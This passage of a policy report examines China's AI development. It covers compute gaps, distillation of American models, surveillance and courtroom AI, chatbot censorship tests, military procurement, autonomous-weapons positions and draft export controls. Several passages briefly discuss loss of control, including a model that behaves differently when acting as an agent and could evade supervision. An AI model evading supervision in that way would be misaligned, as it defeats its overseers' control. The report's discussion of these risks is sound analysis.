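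A score also describes only one copy of a model, so two countries with equally good models could still differ greatly in what they can do with them. The country with more chips can run more copies, run them faster and try more experiments for the next model. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

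Chinese developers have partly made up for this with distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. SCSP reports that Anthropic attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to four Chinese firms. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that Chinese developers were using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineers have also made real advances, and that benchmarks can't separate these from the gains due to distillation. But to the extent that distillation explains the progress, a small gap is weak evidence of how fast China could advance alone, or whether it could overtake the United States.

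Anthropic and OpenAI began to police distillation much more strictly in September, and a US rule in force since 19 November restricts Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. DeepSeek's researchers thought China's gap with the most advanced AI could grow to nine months if distillation became impossible. Zhipu, which now trades as Z.AI, has missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because of the new safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of the usual six months, if it loses all its foreign compute. A successor to Kimi K3 would then arrive in July 2027 at the earliest. Unless another Chinese company matched Mythos Preview sooner, China would take at least 15 months to do so instead of eleven.

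### What the state plans and pays for

*How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes a common American argument that the US can't slow down because China won't. Beijing has shown no wish to slow down. Its foreign ministry dismissed a September proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). But a government can refuse to slow down because it wants ordinary economic growth, without believing that AGI is near or that the first country to build it wins.

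Most recent studies of Chinese policy hold that Beijing mainly wants useful AI. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes officials focused on spreading AI widely at home in ways they can monitor and steer. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, thinks China wants to dominate by having the rest of the world adopt its cheap models, and doubts that Beijing expects the strongest model to decide the contest. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, describes how adoption could reinforce itself, as wide use of open models helps developers improve them and so attracts more users, and use in factories strengthens Chinese industry.

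The AI Plus adoption targets and the public support for factory uses and robotics fit this view. In Shanghai in July, Xi called AI a "new engine of global economic growth" that was moving into the physical world, according to the translation read on the Trivium China Podcast.

The opposing view is that the Chinese government also wants AGI and aims to get there first. Jacob Helberg, then a member of the commission that later published Luong's paper, said in November 2024 that China was racing towards AGI, at a time when the commission was asking Congress for an American crash programme. The best new evidence for this view is the Five-Year Plan's phrase about exploring pathways towards general AI. City plans had used the term earlier, as in May 2023, when the city of Beijing issued measures to promote "general AI" with support for compute, data and research.

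The Chinese term has two meanings, and the wording doesn't show which is intended. Much of the Beijing city document concerns large models and their use in government services, medicine, finance and driving. A city could adopt all of these measures without believing that machines will soon match people at most mental work.

Spending is a better test of whether the Chinese state is racing to AGI. The national AI fund invested roughly 145 million dollars in DeepSeek, about the same as a single 150-million-dollar contract for Nvidia chips in Indonesia that Moonshot recently abandoned. In February 2025, Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than six times the size of the whole national fund. If the state were paying for a race to AGI, its direct investments in the leading developers would surely be larger.

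The evidence from chips is harder to interpret. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's attention to other kinds of progress both to Beijing's priorities and to the limits on developers. A company short of chips will concentrate on cheap, efficient models whatever its government wants, so its products alone don't show what the government is aiming for. Beijing's own choices about chips are better evidence. Parekh notes that it has been blocking imports from Nvidia and pressing companies to buy Chinese chips, even though Nvidia's chips provide more than 25 times as much AI compute this year as Huawei's. If Beijing thought AGI was two or three years away and that coming second would be a disaster, it would want every good chip it could get.

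However, Washington can cut off foreign chips at any time, as it showed in November, so a government planning for a long race might accept weaker models now to secure its own chip supply later. The import policy is therefore good evidence that China is not rushing to build AGI, but only weak evidence that it has no lasting interest in it.

### What the companies want

The heads of the leading developers speak about AGI far more plainly than officials do. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that AGI was the company's goal and that its problem was access to advanced chips, not money. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's main aim. That September he called AGI a certainty, and only a step towards "superintelligence" that would surpass people. Moonshot and Zhipu also present AGI as their goal.

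Some of this talk of AGI is surely sincere, since Liang kept DeepSeek on research for years while rivals pursued customers. But a company would also talk this way to attract researchers and investors, and Alibaba sells the computing that a race to AGI would require.

A founder's ambition, even if sincere, isn't state policy. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) gives commercial reasons for behaviour that foreigners often attribute to the Chinese government. Start-ups publish their models to attract attention, money and staff, and because they lack the chips to serve many users themselves. Alibaba probably kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 on its own servers because it has a large cloud business, though it later resumed publishing its top models.

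Webster also suggests why officials may be content to let companies chase the frontier from a few months behind. Several Chinese experts told Webster that if advanced AI turns out to be dangerous in some unexpected way, the Americans will probably find out first, giving Beijing time to react. This argument assumes that the first accident would be visible and would stay in the country where it happened, and both assumptions are doubtful if the accident involves losing control of an AI system.

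### Signs of a state-led sprint

If Beijing decided to race for AGI, it would probably have to concentrate its scarce chips in one or two places. It has taken small steps in this direction. Under the Five-Year Plan, the central government is taking more control over where data centres go, as Osaji notes, and is studying very large computing clusters. But planning where to build is a much smaller step than taking chips from some companies to give to others. Chinese developers still compete with each other for the available compute, and Moonshot got most of its Nvidia compute from data centres outside China, under its own contracts.

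Secrecy would be another sign that China aims to get there first, but the evidence mostly suggests openness. Moonshot promised to publish Kimi K3's weights within two weeks of announcing the model, and Xi publicly encouraged open source the day after the announcement. However, in July the commerce ministry was reported to be in talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export limits on models. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium expects Beijing to seek some control over the pace of releases, perhaps by delaying the publication of weights until a model passes a security review. Such control could be the start of secrecy, but it could also reflect concern about cyber attacks.

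China has no publicly known central AGI project. The state has spread its money over many firms, and Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, calls the Chinese approach "managed pluralism". A secret project might exist, but one at the scale of the American companies would be hard to hide for long, because it would need power, experienced engineers and a great many chips, which are scarce in China. A small project would be easier to hide but much less likely to reach AGI first.

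There is also no public sign that the state is drafting researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travel to the United States, which suggests that Beijing sees them as a national asset. But they still choose their employers and their work. After the November chip rule, a researcher at a leading Chinese technology company told The Information that he and many colleagues were thinking of giving up AI training.

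## AI in policing, censorship and the armed forces

The Chinese state has no visible crash programme for AGI, but its police, censors and armed forces buy a great deal of AI. They affect safety law because they don't want it to hinder the tools they buy, and because they serve a Party that has its own reasons to fear a technology it can't control.

### What police and AI firms give each other

A Chinese police force that buys facial recognition often gives its supplier data as well as money. The supplier needs huge numbers of faces, filmed from different angles, to train its software, and street cameras record them. In August 2018 a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system able to store and analyse at least 30 million faces, roughly the population of the province. The supplier can then reuse what it has learned, for example by adapting software that tracks suspects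 from one camera to the next so that it tracks shoppers around a store.

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tested whether the data help. They matched 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms with nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and with the official register of new software. They compared firms that won their first police contract in a place with many surveillance cameras per person to firms that won their first in a place with few.

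Over three years, the firms in camera-rich places released about 1.9 more commercial products than those in places with few cameras, a gain equal to 20% of their output before the contract. They also released 2.9 more products for government. But even the firms in places with few cameras released about 5.8 more commercial products than before, so the extra data explain only about a quarter of the growth in camera-rich places. The rest presumably comes from other benefits of a police contract, such as money and contacts.

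The economists did not observe any transfers of data. They inferred firms' access from the number of cameras, which is reasonable but indirect. Firms in places with more cameras were also older and better funded, though the two groups' output had followed the same path before the contracts. A founder of a leading AI firm said in 2019, "Government data are the biggest source of data for AI firms like us."

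*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a second study, examines whether fear of unrest drives these purchases and whether they work. It combines the contracts with 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. Police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after local unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation above average (about 18 extra events), purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 of a contract, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts.

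Something else, such as a local boom, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. So the economists also used the weather, which affects whether people gather in the street but should have little other influence on what software the police buy. Unrest predicted from the weather had a larger effect, of about 0.38. However, the method splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 splits was only 0.24, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

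The technology also seems to suppress unrest. Where the police already owned one standard deviation more facial recognition, weather that usually favours unrest had about a quarter less effect than usual, and about half its usual effect where they had also bought more cameras. AI bought by schools, hospitals and state banks made no clear difference, so the explanation is probably policing rather than better local government in general.

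The suppliers gained too. A firm whose first police contract followed unrest released about ten extra products in the two years after that contract, an increase of 49%, about half of them commercial. Such firms also became more likely to export.

Both studies measure innovation mainly by counting products. This is a rough measure, but the results are similar for major releases alone and for video-based facial recognition, which is harder to build. The program that sorted the products by customer was right only 72% of the time. *AI-tocracy* infers the political motive from the timing of a contract. It does not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability, or that repression is the main reason for its strength in AI.

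This exchange probably matters much less for frontier models. Language models learn mostly from text and code, and the police have no special supply of either on the scale required. The technology now tends to flow from commercial developers to the police. A police bureau can download an open-weight model from DeepSeek and run it without giving DeepSeek money or data. The two studies are good evidence of an alliance between police and industry in facial recognition up to 2020, but they don't show that repression helps China reach the frontier.

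### Language models in policing and the courts

Many local police bureaus announced in 2025 that they had begun to use DeepSeek's models, according to *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025). The bureaus mentioned using them to predict risks, dispatch officers and analyse data. In Weiyuan county, in the western province of Gansu, the police said their system analyses suspects' movements and vehicles' features to help decide where to send officers. Cameras could already identify people by their faces. Officials hope that newer AI will combine these identifications with all their other records quickly enough for them to act on the results.

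The same AI system often serves both ordinary city management and political control. In 2023 the town of Zhangjiang, in Shanghai, invited bids for an AI platform that could spot illegal parking and misplaced bicycles, and also "monitor crowd gatherings in real time and trigger alarms". Baidu won the bid.

Prosecutors in Shanghai use the 206 System, built by the speech-recognition company iFlyTek, to help decide whether to arrest a suspect. Two academics with inside access found that it weighs more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors gave the defence the system's recommendation but did not fully disclose its data, algorithms or accuracy. By October 2024, 89 judicial bodies, including 28 courts, were using iFlyTek's language model.

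The Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that AI would only assist judges and never make rulings. In practice, the distinction is less clear. A newer system in Shanghai recommends sentences, and if it recommends prison when the prosecutor favours probation, the prosecutor must explain why and submit a form for approval. Ryan and colleagues quote an official account with two examples of this check, and in both the prosecutor favours a more lenient sentence than the system recommends. The extra paperwork will often lead officials to accept the system's recommendation. In Xinjiang, police had orders to follow an earlier surveillance platform without question, though its first versions wrongly marked some people as high-risk.

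Chinese courts already convict 99.7% of defendants, so AI can hardly raise that rate. It is more likely to affect who is detained before trial and how long they stay in prison. Ryan and colleagues think AI worsens existing threats in the justice system rather than creating new ones.

Most of this evidence comes from tenders, state media and company advertising. The ASPI researchers warn that officials and vendors both have a motive to exaggerate, and that some of the capabilities may so far exist only in marketing. The sources are therefore better evidence of what the authorities want than of what their systems can do.

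### Censorship

Chinese law makes internet companies responsible for what their users post, and this duty has created a market for automated censorship. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance developed tools to screen their own platforms and now sell such tools to smaller companies. The software scans text, images, sound and video, and can delete banned material within seconds.

Automated censorship still needs people. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for content reviewers and found that companies rely on these workers to handle satire, coded language and sudden changes in what is politically sensitive. Software is also weak in languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan. Companies have little commercial reason to build models for so few customers, so the state pays for their development, with the stated aim of monitoring what people say in those languages.

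Chatbots allow a different kind of censorship because they can omit information without the user noticing. Ryan and colleagues tested this with 200 images, including photographs of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the 2019 Hong Kong protests and Party leaders. They asked four Chinese models and two American ones to describe each image and explain its likely meaning in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and ran each test three times.

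The Chinese models refused to answer, or avoided the sensitive details, more often than the American ones. Refusals were especially common when a Singapore-based company hosted the model, but they also occurred with American hosts, so at least some of the censorship must be in the trained model itself. Alibaba's Qwen3 VL had the strongest signs of censorship, and its answers about Tiananmen differed more between English and Chinese than those of most other models.

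OpenAI's ChatGPT also moderated its answers to sensitive pictures, while Google's Gemini was the most open. DeepSeek's model left out a good deal, but it was small and may not have recognised what the pictures showed. In CIVICUS's interview *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), Fergus Ryan, the study's lead author, called this quiet rewriting "informational gaslighting".

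### What the armed forces buy

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) expects future wars to be "intelligentized", meaning that AI and related technologies will shape how forces find targets, make decisions and fight. The Pentagon's annual reports to Congress have described one version of this idea, which the PLA calls multi-domain precision warfare. Commanders would use AI and large amounts of data to find weak points in an opponent's network of sensors, communications and weapons, and then strike them with several services at once.

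The PLA draws on civilian companies and universities for this technology under a policy called military-civil fusion. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping wanted roughly the reverse, for arms makers to produce goods for the civilian economy. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi made it a central part of defence policy, though officials now use the phrase less in public.

The largest public study of the results is *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded to 1,560 organisations in 2023 and 2024. An earlier CSET study found that most of the PLA's AI equipment suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010.

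The newer records give a more mixed picture. Of the 15 organisations with the most contracts, 11 were state-owned companies or research institutions tied to the defence sector. But among the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were firms that reported no state ownership. Together they won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. McFaul and colleagues caution that many of these firms almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

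Some of the work is plainly military. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 14 AI-related defence contracts in two years, according to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. The contracts included a maritime "kill web" (a network linking sensors to weapons), software to track fast-moving targets, and work on drone swarms. Tengden, a company that is not state-owned, supplied the PLA with a complete military drone, the TB-001 (Defense One, 2025). Other products are harder to classify, such as a system that helps sea robots find fish but could also help militia boats coordinate a blockade.

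A contract notice shows only that the PLA has chosen a supplier, not that it has a working weapon. The supplier must still deliver something that works outside the laboratory, units must train with it, and commanders must trust it enough to use it in a war. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. The average contract might pay for a prototype or some software, but not for training a frontier model. CSET also defines "AI-related" broadly, to include virtual reality, logistics and factory robots.

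The records can also understate military use of AI because they leave out classified contracts, which probably cover many of the most important weapons. They are more useful for showing a trend. From May to December 2024, the PLA published about a fifth more notices than in the same months of 2023, and their total value was 12.5% higher.

### China's position on human control of weapons

In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no means of verification. It covers the final decision but not the software that warns leaders of an attack, and faulty warnings from that software could mislead them.

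On conventional weapons China supports some limits, but defines what it would ban very narrowly. In 2018 it told UN talks in Geneva that it favoured a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on their development. A Chinese working paper in 2022 listed five features of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon:

- It is lethal.
- It operates without human control through the whole course of its task.
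- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately.
- It can learn and extend its abilities beyond what people expect.

If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, almost no real weapon would qualify. A drone that chooses its own targets but has an off switch would be acceptable. The third and fifth features come close to describing loss of control, so Beijing has accepted in principle that some machines should never be used, though its definition places very little restriction on the PLA.

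The PLA also has a military reason to avoid a stricter line. A remotely controlled weapon needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam. The earlier CSET study noted that the PLA may compensate for its vulnerable networks by putting AI on the weapon itself, which could operate partly or fully on its own. Every army that expects jamming has this incentive, so promises of human control will be hardest to keep in the kind of war the PLA is preparing for.

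In 2023, governments at the UN arms talks in Geneva asked a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons, without deciding its legal form. On 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start writing the rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft the text, and governments have still not decided whether it will be binding. The conference works by consensus, so China did not block the decision. A text based on China's five features would allow nearly everything the PLA is known to be buying.

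### How far the rules exempt the state

Chinese AI law does not give the police one general exemption. It leaves them room in several narrower ways.

The 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so the operator of a model that only police officers or soldiers use doesn't have to register or test it under those measures. The Personal Information Protection Law covers state bodies and requires them to stay within their legal powers. But they don't need consent to process personal information when their duties require it, and they don't have to inform people if doing so would impede those duties. If they break the rules, the law relies mainly on their superiors to correct and discipline them.

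Rules on facial recognition that took effect in June 2025 allow cameras in public places where public security requires them. They also exempt the use of facial data for research and for training algorithms, the step from which suppliers gain most. The CAC issued the rules with the Ministry of Public Security, whose police are among the largest users of the technology.

The armed forces are further outside the regulatory system. The Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law leave military networks and data to separate rules made by the Central Military Commission, the high command that Xi chairs. The European Union's AI Act also excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

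China could still pass a law on severe risks with exemptions like these. Companies train nearly all of its frontier models, so a law could bind the developers without covering the police or the PLA. This would leave a gap if, for example, a military unit later retrained a tested open-weight model for cyber attacks, because the original tests would provide little information about the retrained model. Security bodies might also resist a duty to report dangerous capabilities, because some of these, such as finding flaws in software, are valuable to them.

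### Why the Party might want controllable AI

Since 2017 Chinese policy has called for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable". Ryan and colleagues argue that this means political control, with safety serving the state rather than the individual. Their best evidence is a set of test questions that a Chinese university and a state standards institute published in 2024 to check models against the security standard for generative AI. The set classifies a question about how to plan a peaceful demonstration as a violation of socialist values.

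This describes the content standard well, but it doesn't cover all Chinese thinking about AI safety. TC260's safety framework has included preventing loss of control among its principles since version 2.0, in September 2025. A system that escaped human control would threaten the Party regardless of the political content of its output. The Chinese government has spent decades preventing rival centres of power from forming, so it has an obvious motive to stop an AI system from becoming one, whether or not foreign governments ask it to regulate.

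Developers can also train a model to refuse questions about biological weapons in much the same way as they train it to refuse questions about Tiananmen.

But success at censorship could also give officials false confidence in a model's safety. A model can refuse every political question it is supposed to refuse and still be able to attack a power grid. It may also behave differently when it acts as an agent with access to other computers. Censors can judge a model by reading its answers, but testing for loss of control requires experiments that give the model a chance to evade supervision.

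A Chinese AI safety law could handle severe risks well and still leave people no safer from their own government. *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (The Strategist, 2025), by ASPI researchers, argues that the term should also cover abuse by authoritarian governments. Beijing has no reason to accept that definition. Foreign governments that want China to regulate frontier models may therefore have to welcome rules written partly by the people who run China's surveillance.

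## Open models, export rules and influence abroad

Chinese companies sell surveillance systems abroad, but they give away many of their best language models. The government likes the influence that free models bring, but it also knows that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. In July 2026 Xi urged the world to encourage open source, and three months later the commerce ministry proposed export controls on the most capable Chinese models.

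### How a free model brings influence

Suppose the health ministry of a country with no frontier developer wants a chatbot in its own language. It can download a Chinese model for free, keep it forever and run it on its own machines. To make the model useful, the ministry trains it further on local medical documents, which requires servers, software and engineers. It may rent the servers from Alibaba, which made the model, or buy Huawei machines that already run it well. A year later a better model from the same family appears, and upgrading to it costs less than starting again with an American one.

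Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that the influence comes from this last step. No one can take away the weights the ministry already has, but it depends on the next release because an old model soon falls behind.

Chinese companies already sell many of the services that go with an AI model. Alibaba uses its free Qwen models to draw customers to its cloud business. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement, and the company's revenue from paid access has reportedly tripled since the model's release. Huawei launched a cloud region in Egypt together with an Arabic language model, and promises to train 300,000 people in Pakistan and 150,000 in sub-Saharan Africa.

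The link to chips is weaker. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format that it said it had designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had its newest model running on the day it came out this spring. But Sharma notes that moving a Chinese model to American chips still takes only days. China is also short of AI chips, so it can hardly supply many other countries soon. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, but it withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure.

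Sharma compares this with telecoms. Cheap state credit helped Huawei and ZTE build networks across the developing world, and the countries that bought them found them hard to replace. The United States had the same problem at home, where the approved cost of removing Chinese equipment from rural networks rose from 1.9 billion dollars to 4.98 billion. Sharma accepts that a model is much easier to replace than a radio mast, but the comparison holds better for the data centres, training schemes and contracts that come with it.

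Some Chinese scholars hope that models will also spread Chinese rules. Zhang Huibin, a law professor, calls this "using technology to carry rules" and expects countries that adopt the models to accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with them (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). This is plausible for file formats and software tools, and partly true of censorship, some of which is built into the trained model. But a foreign ministry that downloads Qwen has no reason to copy China's system for registering chatbots, and its engineers can retrain the model to answer questions it avoids.

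The companies have motives for releasing open models beyond the attention, money and shortage of chips that Webster describes. Li Zixuan, an executive at Zhipu, said that a Chinese company has to publish its models to enter the American market, because customers there won't send their data to a Chinese service. *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, published in The Strategist, cites technicians at Moonshot, however, who said that the research team there favoured open release while the marketing team wanted the stronger revenue of closed models.

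China's security services also benefit from open models. Cheung and Wang point out that a government office, bank or military unit that holds a model's weights can run it offline and train it on classified data, and that no supplier can switch it off. Some people inside the state would therefore oppose a ban on publishing weights, although officials could presumably arrange private copies for themselves.

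### What the adoption figures show

Downloads of Chinese open models passed those of American ones for the first time in 2025. Developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Qwen on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, the most for any model family there. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen. Cheung and Wang also report rapid adoption in Africa and Latin America.

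These numbers are a poor measure of use. One company's servers may download the same file thousands of times, and a service with a million users may download it only once. A variant can be a student's experiment that nobody ran again. The comparison with American downloads also leaves out the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which many people use but nobody can download. A country could lead in downloads and still supply a small share of the world's AI. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) therefore urged policymakers to study how people deploy Chinese models before acting on them.

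The figures are an even weaker measure of dependence. The best-known regional models in Southeast Asia deliberately use a mix of American and Chinese base models, and African projects for "sovereign" AI rely heavily on American cloud services and grants. Sharma asks whether a ministry could retrain on an American model next quarter. If it could, it is still free to choose between suppliers, which seems to be the normal situation for now.

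### Surveillance systems

Sales of surveillance equipment give a supplier stronger influence over the buyer, who needs cameras, servers and years of maintenance. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues used a dataset of international deals for facial recognition and other advanced technologies to study this trade. They found that China has a comparative advantage in facial recognition. It is more likely than other countries to export the technology, and the difference is larger than for other frontier technologies.

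The economists also found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than mature democracies to import facial recognition from China. They found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States, or in imports of other frontier technologies from China, so these governments were not simply buying whatever China sells. Autocracies and weak democracies bought more in years of domestic unrest, much as Chinese police do, and the purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of their institutions.

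The study does not prove that the cameras caused the decline, because a government that is turning authoritarian may well buy cameras and weaken its courts at the same time. But the timing suggests that buyers want the technology for political control, and that Chinese firms can earn money abroad from skills they first developed for the police at home.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) quotes his call to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Many foreign observers took this as a promise that China would keep releasing free models.

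Webster reads the speech more cautiously. The first of Xi's four views on international AI development was openness, but the second was to strengthen awareness of risk and ensure "security and controllability". Near the end, Xi also called for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about open source goes back to the 2017 development plan, whose drafters could not have been thinking of today's language models. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

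At the same conference, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Its stated aim is to close the "intelligence gap" between rich and developing countries. The NPC Standing Committee ratified the founding agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026).

Cheung and Wang compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which Beijing set up about a decade ago to lend to developing countries. WAICO mainly offers access to models instead of finance. The bank can refuse a loan, but WAICO can't withhold a model that anyone can download, so a country that only wants Kimi K3 gains little by joining. Trivium China (2026) sees the organisation as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance, and warns that China has abandoned many such platforms.

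None of the WAICO work that Cheung and Wang describe involves inspecting developers or punishing members. China ratified the agreement that creates the organisation, but that did not commit it to limits on its own models. If members later wrote safety rules together, Beijing would still have to turn them into Chinese law before they could bind DeepSeek or Alibaba, and the rules would not bind American developers.

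China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 covers safety more fully. Its thirteen points include risk assessment, testing, sharing information about threats and stricter treatment of riskier systems. But these are proposals to the world at large, with no members and nobody to carry them out. WAICO, which Premier Li Qiang proposed on the day the plan came out, could eventually take them on, though its founders have so far mostly promoted access and training.

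### The turn towards control

In June 2026, Chinese officials began closed-door talks about limiting foreign access to the country's best AI models. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, the commerce ministry led the talks and the state planning agency took part. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises Reuters' findings from July that the limits might cover open as well as closed models, and that officials had discussed making it an offence under the National Security Law to steal or leak model technology. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) reports that the talks had also reached chip firms by late July.

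Legal scholars had been working on the same problem. At a roundtable in May, convened by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed to treat open-source technology in three tiers:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only file paperwork with regulators.
- Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
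- Developers would in principle not publish core technology that bears on national security, or would open it only within strict limits.

Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models whose weights nobody may publish. It would cover any model that could help someone work out how to make biological or chemical weapons, or whose published weights would help someone find weaknesses in computer systems. Neither Huang's list nor Chen's system of tiers is law, but the list more closely resembles a law on severe risks because it depends on what a model can do.

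An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing model weights changes little. The engineer argued that few people have the compute to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, which has enough compute, already has better models. This is a fair point about states, but it is less reassuring about criminals, who can rent hardware by the hour and may need only one successful attack.

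### What the October draft covers

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The draft adds 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI and the rest solar power and biomedicine. The public could comment until 15 November. The commerce ministry announced that one part of the draft took effect at once (商务部, 2026). Companies must register before they export any of the listed technologies, until the final catalogue replaces this temporary rule.

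The draft would ban a few AI exports outright, including technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and any large model trained on what the state classifies as "core data". A longer list of exports would need a licence, including AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities.

General-purpose models are on the licence list too. 荣智慧 (2026) explains in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine 南风窗, that a model's core technology is covered if training took at least 10^26 operations, the model has at least two trillion parameters, or it ranks among the world's top ten. Agents have separate thresholds, such as the ability to use at least 200 outside tools and choose between them with 90% accuracy. The threshold for clusters is 10,000 AI chips.

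The exemptions are so wide that most foreign users would notice no effect. The commerce ministry set them out in answers to reporters, which 央视新闻 (CCTV News) published.

| What happens | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| A foreigner downloads a model whose weights are already public | Outside the controls |
| A foreigner uses a model through an app, a website or an API (a connection to the developer's servers) | Outside the controls |
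| A company publishes the weights of a new model on the licence list | Automatic licence, granted almost at once |
| A company runs such a model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| A foreign customer installs such a model, still unpublished, on its own servers | Licence needed |

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is above the size limit, but it is exempt because Moonshot has published it. DeepSeek V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters, but it would be covered because of its world ranking if it were not also public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is large and closed, so Baidu would need a licence to install it in a Jakarta bank's own data centre, though the bank could go on using it over the internet.

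A successor to Kimi K3 would be in a different position from Kimi K3 because its technology is not in the public domain until Moonshot publishes it. Publishing it would therefore count as an export and require the automatic licence. The ministry promises to approve such releases more or less on filing, but the licence still gives officials a formal step before publication. That step matters because developers lose control of the weights once they are out, as Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

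So far officials have applied the registration step gently. By 22 October, six days after the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing, according to 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) reported that MiniMax's registration even covered some models it had not yet released. The founder of a start-up that sells abroad told the same outlet that companies had held back before because they had to guess what the state would allow.

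The draft may change before it becomes final. The ministries last revised the catalogue in 2025, adding technology for battery materials, lithium and gallium. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* dates the draft of that revision to 2 January and the final version to 15 July. At the same pace, the AI controls would become final around the end of April 2027.

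### Safety, leverage or know-how

The commerce ministry gives safety as its first reason for the controls. It says that terrorists or other non-state groups could use AI-written malware against power grids and government systems, and that the controls will help keep AI under human control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) had already found that TC260's September 2025 framework showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models.

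Apart from the ban on malware technology, most of the export rules are not what officials would write if safety were their main motive. They would then judge a model by the harm it could do and withhold dangerous weights from everyone, including people in China, because a criminal in Shenzhen can download them as easily as one in Lagos. Instead, open release gets the quickest licence, although it is the one kind of export that nobody can reverse. The rules also use a model's world ranking. Compute and parameter count are at least rough signs of danger, but ranking is not, because a model is just as dangerous after it slips from tenth place to eleventh.

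The draft is what one would expect of a rule meant mainly to protect know-how. It covers designs, methods and the ownership of companies, but not products made with most of the listed technologies. A Chinese firm could therefore presumably still sell a complete surveillance system, while needing a licence to transfer the voice-recognition technology inside it. The registration rule applies when a foreigner buys or licenses a technology, or takes control of the company that owns it. The same catalogue treats solar cells in much the same way, though they raise no fears about loss of control.

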